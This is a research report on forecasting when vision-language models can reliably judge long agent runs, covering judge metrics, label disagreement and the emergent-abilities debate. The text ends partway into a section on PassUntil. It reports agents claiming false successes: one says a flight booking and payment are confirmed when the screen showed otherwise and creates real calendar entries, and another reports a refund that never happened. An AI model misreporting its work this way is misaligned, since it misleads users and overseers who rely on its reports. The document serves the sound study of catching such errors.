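# Forecasting when vision-language models can reliably judge long-horizon agent behaviour

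## What a vision-language judge does and how its competence is measured

A vision-language model is a machine-learning model that takes images or video together with text and answers in text or with a score. Early ones such as CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, only score how well an image matches a piece of text. Later ones can read a series of screenshots and write a paragraph about them. Researchers increasingly use these later models to judge AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks by clicking, typing and calling software tools. The judging model reads a record of what the agent did and decides whether it completed the task. This report is about forecasting how soon people will be able to rely on that decision for tasks that take a hundred steps or more.

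### One run and its judge

Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, describe a flight-booking task from joint tests by the Korean and Singaporean AI safety institutes. The agent had a passport number, a date of birth and a card number, and was asked to book a flight and enter it in the user's calendar. It reached the payment page and clicked Pay, and the browser tool's reply included a reminder to take a fresh snapshot of the page. The agent waited instead, then wrote that it could see a message confirming the payment. The browser had returned no such message, and the next snapshot still showed the payment form and its Pay button. The agent clicked something else, skipped the snapshot again, and wrote that it was now looking at the reservation details. It then created two real calendar events, with a reservation number and a "confirmed"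 status, and told the user that the booking was complete.

Someone reading only the last message would pass this run. Someone who compared the message with the page snapshots would not.

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) represents the full record of an agent run, or trajectory, as an alternating sequence of screenshots and actions, (s₀, a₁, s₁, …, a_T, s_T), where T is the number of steps and can range from a handful to several hundred. Most records also include the reasoning the agent wrote before each action. A run is long-horizon when it needs many steps that depend on one another. A judge is a function that takes the user's goal and the run and returns a verdict.

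The judge in the flight-booking tests read a text trace. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) publishes the whole prompt for a judge that also reads images. The model receives the user's instruction, screenshots from selected steps (the last five by default, with a red circle where the agent clicked) and the agent's thoughts and actions as text. The prompt includes a warning that this text may wrongly claim success. Under the prompt's rules, a run fails if a login wall or an outage permanently blocks it, even if the agent behaved sensibly. It also fails if the agent gives a correct answer from memory without checking it on the screen. Detours don't count against a run that eventually succeeds. The model returns a short explanation and then one word, success or fail.

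Five screenshots may be too few for the flight booking. The calendar entries came after the payment page, so a judge that sees only the final steps could easily miss the one screen that contradicts the agent. Designers handle this differently. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a direct judge, which gets a fixed version of the run in a single request, from an agentic judge, which uses tools to open whichever screenshots it needs. Rosset and colleagues break the goal into criteria and select the screenshots most relevant to each. Here, "judge" covers both a bare model and a system built around one.

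### Why use a model at all

The older method is a hand-written checking program. It looks at the address of the final page, a database record or the contents of a file, and it gives the same answer every time. But Lù and colleagues point out that many tasks have several right answers. A spreadsheet can be correct with its rows in another order, and a logo can satisfy a request without matching a reference image pixel for pixel. Someone also has to write a new program for every task. A program that inspects the live machine cannot judge an old recording, because the machine is no longer in that state.

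People can handle all of this, but slowly. For one part of *AgentHorizon*, contributors spent 212.5 hours reviewing 850 recordings, or fifteen minutes each. That pace is tolerable for building a test set. But developers also want to use verdicts as rewards in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. This can take millions of verdicts, and at fifteen minutes each, a million would take 250,000 hours.

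### Outcome and process

An outcome judgement is a verdict on whether the run reached the task's goal. A process judgement is a verdict on how the agent acted along the way, given for each step or each sub-goal. Rosset and colleagues ask for both. The outcome is a yes or no, and the process is a score between 0 and 1, calculated by dividing the points the agent earned on a list of criteria by the points available.

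The two can differ even when nobody has made a mistake. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), a study of customer-service agents, includes a case in which the agent looked up real flights, collected the passenger's details, offered insurance and asked for confirmation, all as the airline's policy required.

The simulated customer then sent the confirmation and the signal that ends the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no turn left to make the booking. The outcome is a failure because no booking exists, but it is hard to say what the agent did wrong.

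### Counting a judge's mistakes

Suppose 100 runs, of which 40 truly succeeded and 60 truly failed, and two judges that read all of them. The numbers are invented.

| | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs accepted (of 40) | 38 | 26 |
| Successful runs rejected | 2 | 14 |
| Failed runs accepted (of 60) | 18 | 6 |
| Failed runs rejected | 42 | 54 |
| Success recall | 95% | 65% |
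| Failure recall | 70% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 10% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Balanced accuracy | 82.5% | 77.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Discriminability (d′) | 2.17 | 1.67 |

Success recall is the share of truly successful runs that the judge accepts, which is 38/40 for the lenient judge. Failure recall is the share of truly failed runs that it rejects, 42/60 for the same judge. The false positive rate is the share of truly failed runs that it accepts, here 18/60. Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right, which is (38 + 42)/100 for the lenient judge and (26 + 54)/100 for the strict one.

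The two judges are equally accurate, but the lenient one accepts three times as many failed runs as the strict one, which rejects seven times as many successful runs. The lenient judge shows leniency bias, a tendency to accept failed runs more often (30% here) than it rejects successful ones (5%). Which judge is preferable depends on how the runs will be used. The strict judge has higher precision, the share of accepted runs that really succeeded, at 81% (26/32) compared with 68% (38/56) for the lenient judge. However, precision also depends on the base rate, the share of all runs that succeeded.

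A judge can also score above chance on accuracy without looking at the runs. If it rejected every run here, it would score 60%. Balanced accuracy, the mean of success recall and failure recall, gives that judge (0 + 100)/2 = 50%, which is chance level whatever the mix of runs.

Cohen's kappa handles the same problem by subtracting the agreement two raters would reach by chance. The lenient judge accepts 56 runs and rejects 44. If it assigned those verdicts at random, it would agree with the truth on 0.40 × 0.56 + 0.60 × 0.44 = 48.8% of runs. It agrees on 80%, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.488)/(1 − 0.488) = 0.61. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa also depends on the mix of successful and failed runs, so comparing kappas from two test sets is risky.

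Discriminability, written d′, comes from signal detection theory. The model assumes that the judge gives each run a hidden score for how successful it looks and accepts runs that score above a threshold. The scores of successful and failed runs form two bell curves of equal width, and d′ is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. It equals z(success recall) + z(failure recall), where z is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For the lenient judge, d′ is z(0.95) + z(0.70) ≈ 1.645 + 0.524 ≈ 2.17.

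d′ separates how well a judge tells runs apart from where its threshold is set. If the lenient judge's threshold were raised until it rejected 90% of failures, as the strict judge does, then under this model it would still accept about 81% of successes, against the strict judge's 65%. Its accuracy would rise from 80% to between 86% and 87% with no improvement in perception, and a forecaster who saw only the accuracy figures might mistake that for progress. The bell curves are an assumption, and d′ becomes infinite when either recall reaches 100%, so small test sets can give implausible values.

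### Three things "competent" can mean

The most common meaning of competence is agreement with people on outcomes, which depends on the rules used to score them. If an agent reads the emails it was supposed to read but also deletes a few, the outcome is a failure under the guidelines of Rosset and colleagues, because no reasonable user would accept the side effect. Sun and colleagues would record a success if the task got done, and lower the run's score on a separate scale for alignment with the user's intent. The same verdict from a judge could therefore be right under one set of rules and wrong under the other.

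Agreement on process requires more of a judge than agreement on outcome. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for computer-use agents, requires the judge to do three things at every step: identify which sub-goal the agent is pursuing, decide whether that sub-goal is feasible at this point, and decide whether the step advances or completes it. A run of several hundred steps therefore needs several hundred verdicts. Good outcome scores are weak evidence that a judge can deliver these, because it may have judged the outcome correctly from the last screen without assessing the path.

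A judge also needs to be reliable when the agent's account of itself is wrong. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls a run a false success when the agent claims completion but the state of the system shows otherwise. One example is an airline agent that reports a changed reservation and a $686 refund when the database holds neither. Honest failures, in which the agent admits that it could not finish, are easy to judge because the judge can rely on the admission. A test set full of honest failures can therefore make a judge look reliable even if it would mark most false successes as successful.

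An agent can report a false success without intending to deceive. In one case in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), the agent submitted a product return, the experimenters forged a network response indicating success, and the agent declared the task finished without checking the order status. In the flight booking case, the record contains the payment form that contradicts the agent, so a careful reader can catch the error. With a forged response, the record may contain no sign of the error, and then even a judge with better vision could only notice that the agent never checked.

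### Human disagreement as a limit

Filling in the table requires knowing which 40 runs succeeded. For real runs, people often judge this from screenshots, and they disagree. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three causes of disagreement: raters interpret the task differently, their attention lapses, or they find two answers reasonable when the form allows only one.

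Only the lapses are errors. Baek and colleagues give an example of a difference in interpretation in which the judge and the human reviewer both had the facts right. An agent had to summarise a list of software issues while leaving out the secrets in them, and it read only the titles. The judge passed it on safety because nothing leaked. The human reviewer marked the criterion as not applicable because the agent had never encountered the secrets and so hadn't shown how it would handle them.

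If one label in ten is wrong at random, a perfect judge scores 90%, and a judge that is right 95% of the time scores about 86% (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1). Label errors can therefore limit how well a test measures further improvement in judges that are already strong. The problem is worse if the errors are not random, as may be the case. When a failed run looks successful enough to fool both the annotators and the judge, the judge's mistake is scored as correct.

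Adding annotators, or sending split votes to a senior reviewer, reduces the random part but does not settle whether the panel is measuring the right thing. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, argues that raters of news summaries can be consistent with one another and still be tracking something other than quality, so an agreement figure describes a judge and a panel together. A weak panel can also make a judge look better than it is. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which proposes comparing a model with each human annotator in turn, warns that someone could deliberately pick inconsistent annotators to make the model win.

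What the annotators see also matters. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work from images and call tools, they received exactly the information the judge had. Sun and colleagues had their annotators read every screenshot, while the judges got five. Giving both the same information tests judgement on equal terms, while showing annotators every screenshot tests whether the verdict is right. A low score on the second test could mean poor reasoning or missing evidence, but that test is closer to what someone who depends on the verdict needs to know.

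### The forecasting question

A forecast of when vision-language models will be able to judge agents must specify the judge, the runs, the threshold and the date. The judge might be one model answering in a single call or a system that makes dozens of calls. The runs might last a dozen steps or several hundred, and the failures might include many false successes or few. Sun and colleagues cite about 90% accuracy as a common working threshold for training rewards, but other uses need different thresholds, and a judge that strongly favours one verdict could still pass a test based on accuracy alone.

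One testable version of the question is when some vision-language judge will accept at least 90% of truly successful runs and reject at least 90% of truly failed ones, on computer tasks of a hundred steps or more, with experienced reviewers settling the labels. That requires a d′ of at least 2.56. Neither judge in the table qualifies. The better one has a d′ of 2.17, so even with the best threshold it can reach only about 86% on both measures at once.

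The remaining choice is which runs to test the judge on, and it can change the forecast date a great deal. If the runs come from a fixed archive, their difficulty stays the same as judges improve. If they come from whatever agents are current at the time of testing, the tasks get longer and the failures probably get harder to spot, so a judge could quite possibly improve every year without getting any closer to the required standard.

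## The dispute over sudden abilities in language models

Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether language models gain abilities smoothly or suddenly. If judges improve smoothly, a forecaster can extrapolate from their past scores to estimate when they will reach 90%. If abilities tend to arrive suddenly, the scores might stay flat until shortly before judges meet the standard, and extrapolation would miss the coming rise.

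### Abilities missing from smaller models

Developers train a language model to predict the next token, a word or fragment of a word, in a huge body of text. Its average error, called the loss, falls smoothly and predictably as they add computation, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected cases where scores on particular tasks did not improve smoothly. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and argued that nobody could therefore have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a chart of score against model size, the curve stays at chance level up to some size and then rises well above it.

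Many of their examples used few-shot prompting, in which the model is given a few solved problems followed by a new one, without further training. One was an arithmetic test from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 language-model tests. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on it until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) cites earlier results for three-digit addition alone, where a model with 6 billion parameters scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8% and one with 175 billion scored 80%.

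Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, followed a similar curve. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25% on average. Models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did clearly better.

Word in Context, a test of word meaning, was the most awkward example for forecasters. GPT-3 scored no better than chance even at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without any such change in design, so it would have been wrong to infer a basic limitation from the way GPT-3's scores stayed flat as the model grew.

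Some techniques also helped only large models. Chain-of-thought prompting, which leads a model to write out intermediate steps, beat ordinary prompting only once models reached around 100 billion parameters.

Wei and colleagues thought these sizes could change. PaLM with 62 billion parameters scored above chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks where GPT-3 and LaMDA did not, even though they were more than twice its size, possibly because PaLM had better training data. Wei and colleagues also considered whether the scoring could be hiding progress. On six emergent tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers was already falling at sizes where the score had not yet improved. But they could not tell from this at what size the score would start to improve, and they left the explanation open.

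### From a smooth loss to a sharp score

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned that possibility into a quantitative argument. Let N be the number of parameters, and suppose the loss per token follows a power law:

ℓ(N) = (N/c)^α, with c > 0 and α < 0.

The loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token. So

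p = exp(−ℓ(N)),

which rises smoothly towards 1 as the model grows. Now suppose an answer is L tokens long and the scorer gives credit only if every token is right, a metric called exact match. If errors are independent, the chance of a fully correct answer is

exact match ≈ p^L = exp(−L·ℓ(N)).

Counting wrong tokens instead, roughly as token edit distance does, gives a score of about L(1 − p), which falls linearly as p rises. The table shows the results for four hypothetical models, each with about a tenth of the loss of the one before. If loss follows a power law in model size, each step down the table requires multiplying model size by the same factor.

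| Chance p of a correct token | Loss, −ln p | Expected wrong tokens in 30 | Exact match, L = 30 | Exact match, L = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 1.05 | 19.5 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 3 | 4% | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.3 | 74% | 37% |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 97% | 90% |

The largest gain in p, from 0.35 to 0.90, came between the first two models, but it raised exact match over 30 tokens by only four points. Someone who looked only at exact match would therefore see two models that can hardly do the task and then one that usually can.

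The same calculation applies to an agent whose task has 100 steps that must all go right. At 99% reliability per step, it completes the task 37% of the time, and at 99.9%, it does so 90% of the time. A developer who wants a 90% completion rate can therefore tolerate only about one error per 950 steps.

The result depends heavily on the assumption of independence, which Schaeffer and colleagues say outright is false. They keep it because the resulting curves look like the published ones. A model could also reach p = 0.90 by getting nine answers in ten entirely right and the tenth entirely wrong, and its exact match would then be 90% rather than 4%. Agents can also sometimes notice a mistake and undo it. The 37% is best read as an illustration of how errors compound, and real agents may do better.

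Single-token answers can also produce jumps. Multiple-choice scoring usually gives a point if the model assigns its highest probability to the right option. If the right option's probability rises from 0.10 to 0.35 while a wrong option stays at 0.40, the score doesn't change, but a small further rise to above 0.40 earns the full point. The Brier score, which measures the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the correct answer, improves throughout the rise.

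Small test sets can make a weak ability look absent. A model that gets each token right with probability p = 0.25 gets a five-token answer right about once in a thousand attempts, so it has roughly a 91% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions.

### Testing the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested this on the four GPT-3 models then publicly available, which ranged from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. Accuracy on longer answers showed the familiar jump when scored by exact match. When the researchers rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, performance improved smoothly with size. They then generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model got answers exactly right more often than chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L implies.

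They could not query most of the other models with reported emergent abilities, so they surveyed the published BIG-Bench results. They reasoned that jumps caused by the models themselves should appear under most sensible metrics. At most 5 of the 39 metrics showed any sign of emergence, and exact match and multiple-choice grade accounted for more than 92% of the cases in a hand-labelled list. On LaMDA, whose outputs were public, jumps under the multiple-choice grade disappeared when they switched to the Brier score. The paper also warns that a few jumps could be luck, since about 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 model families give some 88,000 curves.

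In their last experiment, the researchers made abilities seem to emerge suddenly in vision models, where they knew of no earlier reports of this. Small networks learned to compress and rebuild photographs, and their average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers instead counted only images rebuilt to within a chosen error cutoff, the ability seemed to appear abruptly. Other networks learned to classify handwritten characters, and their accuracy also rose steadily, but the improvement seemed abrupt when the researchers required every character in a set to be correct.

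This proves that a metric can create the appearance of a jump, but not that every published jump arose that way. The paper's limitations section says that nothing in the paper rules out real emergent abilities. Schaeffer was less guarded in an article from Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, where he said that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

### When only a complete answer is useful

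The most practical objection is that people often need the whole answer to be correct. Berti and colleagues give the sum 4237 + 5487 = 9724. A model that answers 2724 is only one edit away from the correct answer but is off by 7,000. Niroula, in personal notes on the debate, suggests that most of the problems people care about, such as reading a medical scan or forecasting the weather, are non-linear in the error per token. Similarly, an agent that fills in every field of a flight booking form correctly but never pays has not booked the flight.

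For uses like these, exact match is the right metric, and a rise from 4% to 74% is a real change in what the model is good for. This is consistent with the p^L argument, which is about whether someone could have predicted the change. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric depends on what people want.

Much of the disagreement seems to come from using "sudden" to mean either a large change in a useful score over a small range of model sizes or a change that earlier measurements gave no sign of. Berti and colleagues object, for example, that the GPT-3 results with extra test questions look smooth only on a logarithmic axis, where a climb from under 10% to nearly 100% takes up little space. They are right that the change is still sudden in the first sense, but a logarithmic axis is a reasonable choice for checking the second, because it makes small models' rare successes visible.

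Their criticism of the BIG-Bench survey is stronger. The survey flagged a curve as possibly emergent by dividing its total range by the typical change from one model to the next, and by their account it required a ratio above 100. Most readers would see a jump in four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, but the range is 85 points and the median step is 10, so the ratio is only 8.5. The count of 5 metrics in 39 is therefore partly due to the strict cutoff, though the hand-labelled list, which did not use the cutoff, points the same way.

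### Jumps under smoother metrics

If the metric fully explained the jumps, a continuous metric should remove all of them. Wei and colleagues had already rescored three emergent tasks with metrics that give partial credit, and the jumps remained. One of these metrics was BLEU, which compares short word sequences in the output with those in a reference answer. Schaeffer and colleagues show that BLEU is itself a sharp metric, which weakens the evidence from the rescoring. A three-word output identical to its reference scores zero, because BLEU also counts matching four-word sequences and a three-word output contains none.

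Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) ran a better test in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models from scratch, from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 datasets. They plotted scores against training loss instead of size. Models with the same loss had nearly the same scores, whether they were small and trained for a long time or larger and trained briefly.

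On eight datasets, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval and two sets of school mathematics problems), scores stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2, then began to rise. The threshold was about the same for all four, despite their different languages and answer formats.

Du and colleagues rescored the two exams with continuous metrics. The probability given to the right option stayed flat until the same threshold, then rose. The Brier score, where lower is better, improved earlier, but they argue that this early improvement doesn't show knowledge. With four options, a model that always puts all its confidence in A scores 1.5, and one that gives each option 0.25 scores 0.75, though neither has learned anything about the questions. Only a score below 0.75 shows knowledge, and the models reached such scores only after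 the loss had passed the threshold.

They make a similar point about measuring only the probability of the correct answer. That probability can rise because the model is getting better at producing plausible answers in general, which also raises the probabilities of the wrong options. Any metric meant to show early progress at choosing between options has to compare their probabilities.

So a continuous metric can be flat too, and extrapolating from the flat part would have failed. But Du and colleagues found that past the threshold, scores climb gradually as the loss falls. A forecaster who failed to predict where the climb would start would still have had some warning before the models became good.

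The threshold loss of 2.2 also does not transfer to other model families, because it depends on the training text and on how the developer splits that text into tokens. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) did find the same pattern in small models trained on a synthetic recall task, where abilities appeared at about the same loss in all but the smallest model. However, Berti and colleagues cite work by Elhady and colleagues in which two models matched on perplexity, a measure derived from the loss, but differed greatly in their abilities once the data shifted.

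### A metric chosen afterwards

Even if every ability has some metric that improves smoothly, a forecaster still has to find that metric before the jump. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a blog post answering critics, Wei argues that emergence is notable partly because it can't easily be predicted from the curves of smaller models. Once researchers know that a 175-billion-parameter model can add, they can try several metrics and keep the one that gives a straight line. This shows that the smaller models were improving, but not that anyone would have picked that metric in advance or known what value of it corresponded to being able to add.

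For arithmetic, Schaeffer and colleagues have a fairly good answer. Their method is to measure p in small models and raise it to the power L, and they stated their predictions before scoring the outputs. However, it was already well known that the largest GPT-3 could add, and they compared only the general shapes of the formula and the data, without error bounds. Nobody had used the formula to predict the model size at which the ability would appear.

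The conversion is harder for agent tasks. It is easy to define p for a sum, which has one right answer, but a hundred-step computer task can have many right routes and no fixed sequence of tokens to assign a probability to. Researchers have since built methods for predicting task scores from smaller models, and how well those methods have performed on real forecasts is better evidence on this point than any curve redrawn after the fact.

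### Where the dispute stands in 2025 and 2026

The models and most of the tasks in these early experiments are now outdated. By the time of Berti and colleagues' survey, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 96.4% on GSM8K, a set of English mathematics problems on which Du and colleagues' models had at first shown no ability. Later research has shifted from whether the jumps are real to what causes them.

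Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, argue that both sides overlooked chance. Training starts from random numbers, set by a seed, and large models are so expensive that researchers usually train only one at each size. Zhao and colleagues instead trained hundreds of small models. On an addition task with numbers longer than any in training, models of the same size split into those that had learned the general method and those that had not. As size increased, the share of successful runs grew gradually, but the most common result, which a single run is likely to produce, jumped.

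In a hypothetical example, successful training runs score 90% and failed ones score zero, and 20%, 50% and 80% of runs succeed at three increasing model sizes. The average score rises steadily from 18% to 45% to 72%, although no individual model gets any of these scores. Someone with only one run per size will probably see a sudden jump, and the size at which it appears depends partly on luck.

The split persisted when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer, so it is not an effect of strict scoring. They also found it in language models, using a procedure that needed less compute: they reset the last layers of two small Qwen models and retrained each 80 times on news text mixed with MMLU questions. With 10% MMLU questions in the mix, the 0.5-billion-parameter model's runs split into two groups, while the 1.5-billion-parameter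 model consistently scored around chance or better. The lower group scored near zero, well below chance, because those runs had not learned to answer in multiple-choice format at all. Some of the famous MMLU jumps may therefore have had more to do with format than with knowledge. Format can't fully explain the results of Du and colleagues, though, because their models improved from the start on a reading test with a similar format.

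*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined the internal workings of Pythia models at five sizes, with ten seeds each. Pythia's developers published 154 snapshots from each training run. On simple tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one snapshot and the next. Larger models made this jump earlier on average, and some of the smallest never made it. The jump coincided with a change in the model's attention heads, the components that select which earlier tokens to draw on. When the researchers copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from the later snapshot into the earlier one, the earlier snapshot gained most of the ability.

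This is a direct problem for the p^L account, which assumes that p rises smoothly, because p may not do so for a single narrow skill. But these jumps occur during training, on single prompts, in models of at most 410 million parameters. A broad benchmark draws on many skills that models learn at different times, so combining them would probably smooth the curve.

Performance does look smooth in surveys of many models. Berti and colleagues describe a study by Sun and Wang (2025) of two snapshots of a public leaderboard, with 1,186 and 4,569 models. None of its twelve benchmarks showed a sharp transition with size, though several curves were wavy and the largest models did worse on three of the harder tests. Those models come from many developers with different data and methods, so averaging could easily hide a jump within one family. Berti and colleagues also cite Gu and colleagues (2025),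 who mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and found that, as size increased, models went abruptly from memorising almost none of the biographies to memorising many. The jump also appeared in the loss.

A few writers think the dispute should not be about accuracy curves. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, want evidence that the network has reorganised itself internally, so that a simpler description now explains its behaviour, before calling an ability emergent. No accuracy curve can provide that evidence. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, reaches a similar conclusion from philosophy, and treats neural networks as complex systems like those in physics and biology. Forecasters can leave open what counts as "emergent", because a sudden jump in a score is equally hard to predict whatever its cause.

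*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, gives probably the most defensible summary: the metric explains some reported jumps but not all, and researchers still can't say which of the rest reflect changes in a model's internal mechanisms. Nearly all of the evidence comes from text-only models. Berti and colleagues deliberately exclude vision-language models from their survey, and Schaeffer and colleagues produced the sudden abilities they reported in vision models themselves. To find out whether judges of agent runs improve in jumps, researchers would need to examine the judges' own scores.

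## Predicting task scores from smaller or earlier models

A developer can predict the loss of a large language model quite closely by training a few much smaller ones. Predicting the larger model's score on a particular exam is harder, although the score depends on the same kind of token probabilities as the loss. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced the calculation from loss to score to find the step that makes scores harder to predict. Schaeffer also led the mirage paper, which attributed apparent jumps in performance to strict metrics.

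### Where the trend gets lost

The calculation for one multiple-choice question has four stages:

1. The model gives the text of the right answer a log-likelihood, ln p(right). Here p is a probability over the model's whole vocabulary, so the right answer competes with everything else the model could write.
2. The scorer exponentiates this to get p(right).
3. The scorer discards everything except the listed choices and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. The right answer now has q(right) = p(right) / Σᵢ p(choice i).
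4. The model earns a point if q is higher for the right answer than for any other choice.

Schaeffer and colleagues ran this on five families of published models, none larger than 13 billion parameters, and twelve benchmarks. For every question, they measured how closely the result of each stage tracked training compute, the number of arithmetic operations spent on training. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation between log-likelihood and compute was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. Exponentiating doesn't change the models' ranking, so the rank correlations stayed the same. Rescaling to the listed choices cut the share to about 40%, and scoring each answer as right or wrong cut it further. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

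The wrong answers cause the damage. The table follows one question through three hypothetical models of increasing size.

| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| p(right) | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| p of the three wrong choices | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.10, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.05, 0.03, 0.02 |
| q(right) | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Point earned | 1 | 0 | 1 |

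The right answer becomes more probable with every step up in size. But the medium model has also learned enough about the subject to give more probability to one of the wrong answers, so it gets the question wrong. In the real models, the probabilities of right and wrong answers tended to rise together, but for any given p(right), the probability on the wrong answers could vary by several orders of magnitude.

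The Brier score is continuous but has the same problem, because it uses the rescaled probabilities. In the table it gets worse and then better, as q does. On the real benchmarks, Schaeffer and colleagues found that it tracked compute about as poorly as q(right), or slightly worse. A metric can therefore be smooth enough to remove a sudden jump and still be hard to forecast.

This is awkward for forecasters because the metrics that compare the options drift away from the trend, and Du and colleagues argued that those are the metrics that matter.

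### A judge's verdict is also a comparison

A judge can choose only between "success" and "fail". If it puts nearly all its probability on those two words, lowering the probability of one raises the other's by about the same amount, so the ARC result does not carry over directly. The problem arises again when the forecaster looks across runs.

A smooth score on successful runs alone need not predict how well a judge separates successful runs from failed ones. Suppose that over three generations of a judge, the average probability it gives to "success" rises from 0.60 to 0.75 to 0.90 on truly successful runs, and from 0.40 to 0.55 to 0.70 on failed runs. The gap stays at 0.20, so most of the apparent progress on successful runs is growing leniency. The forecaster has to track both averages, or use a measure such as d′ that combines them.

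Many judges also write an explanation before giving a verdict. The explanation usually determines the verdict, so the verdict's probability is likely to be close to 0 or 1 and adds little information. Repeating the judgement many times on the same agent run and counting the verdicts would probably give a better continuous score, but would take more compute.

### Easy and hard questions can move in opposite directions

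An average score can stay flat while scores on some questions rise and scores on others fall. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 models on MMLU, where the overall score jumps above a certain level of compute. They sorted the 14,042 questions into ten groups by how well the models below that level answered them. On the easiest questions, scores rose with compute, dipped, then rose again. On the hardest, scores fell before they rose. Below the jump, the two trends roughly cancelled out, which kept the overall score nearly flat. The overall score began to rise sharply at about the point where scores on the easy questions recovered from their dip.

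One of the hard questions is which way heat does *not* flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. Small models gave the correct answer, from cold to hot without external energy, an average probability of 0.18, the lowest of the four options. They gave 0.29 to the answer that would be right without the word "not". A model that had learned some physics but overlooked the negation would do worse than one that guessed at random.

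Sorting questions into easy and hard groups probably produces part of this pattern by itself. If small models drift below chance on a question as they grow, their low scores put that question in the hard group. This could explain why the groups separate at first, but it explains the later dip on easy questions less well.

Wu and Lo turned the pattern into a forecasting method. They fitted one curve to the easiest third of the questions and another to the hardest third, using only models below the jump, then averaged the two curves and converted the result to accuracy. This predicted the rise better than a standard S-shaped curve on three datasets. However, they located the jump by hand from data that already included it and chose the shapes of the curves knowing what the two trends looked like, neither of which a forecaster could do before the jump.

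Judges might go through a similar phase. A weak judge that can barely follow a run would score near chance on false successes. A somewhat better judge would understand the agent's confident closing message but accept it without checking it against the screenshots, which only a still better judge would do. Scores on false successes would then fall before rising, even as scores on honest failures kept improving. Plotting the two scores separately would reveal this pattern, which an overall accuracy figure would hide.

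### How often extrapolation fails

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that related scores to loss. Scores followed a smooth, predictable curve on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores got worse with scale, went up and down, were very noisy, showed no trend, or improved suddenly.

Small choices in the set-up also changed the conclusions. To compare models trained on different text, researchers have to measure their loss on a common sample. For CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, changing that sample from web text to program code reversed which training text seemed better. CommonsenseQA scores followed a clean trend in one research group's models but rose and fell in another's, where the questions had fewer answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to show no trend in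 one group's models only because their losses covered too narrow a range. A comparison of five judges of similar quality could easily miss a trend for the same reason.

The 39% comes from one set of models and tasks, so it is not a general failure rate. Lourie and colleagues say better measurement might overcome some of the difficulty, and several groups have tried to improve it.

### Finding a signal before the score moves

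If small models score zero on a task, a forecaster can sample more answers to each question. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces PassUntil, which samples a model's answers to a question until r of them pass, where r is usually 1 or 2. The estimated success rate is r/K, where K is the number of attempts. Hu, Liu and colleagues allowed up to 100,000 attempts.

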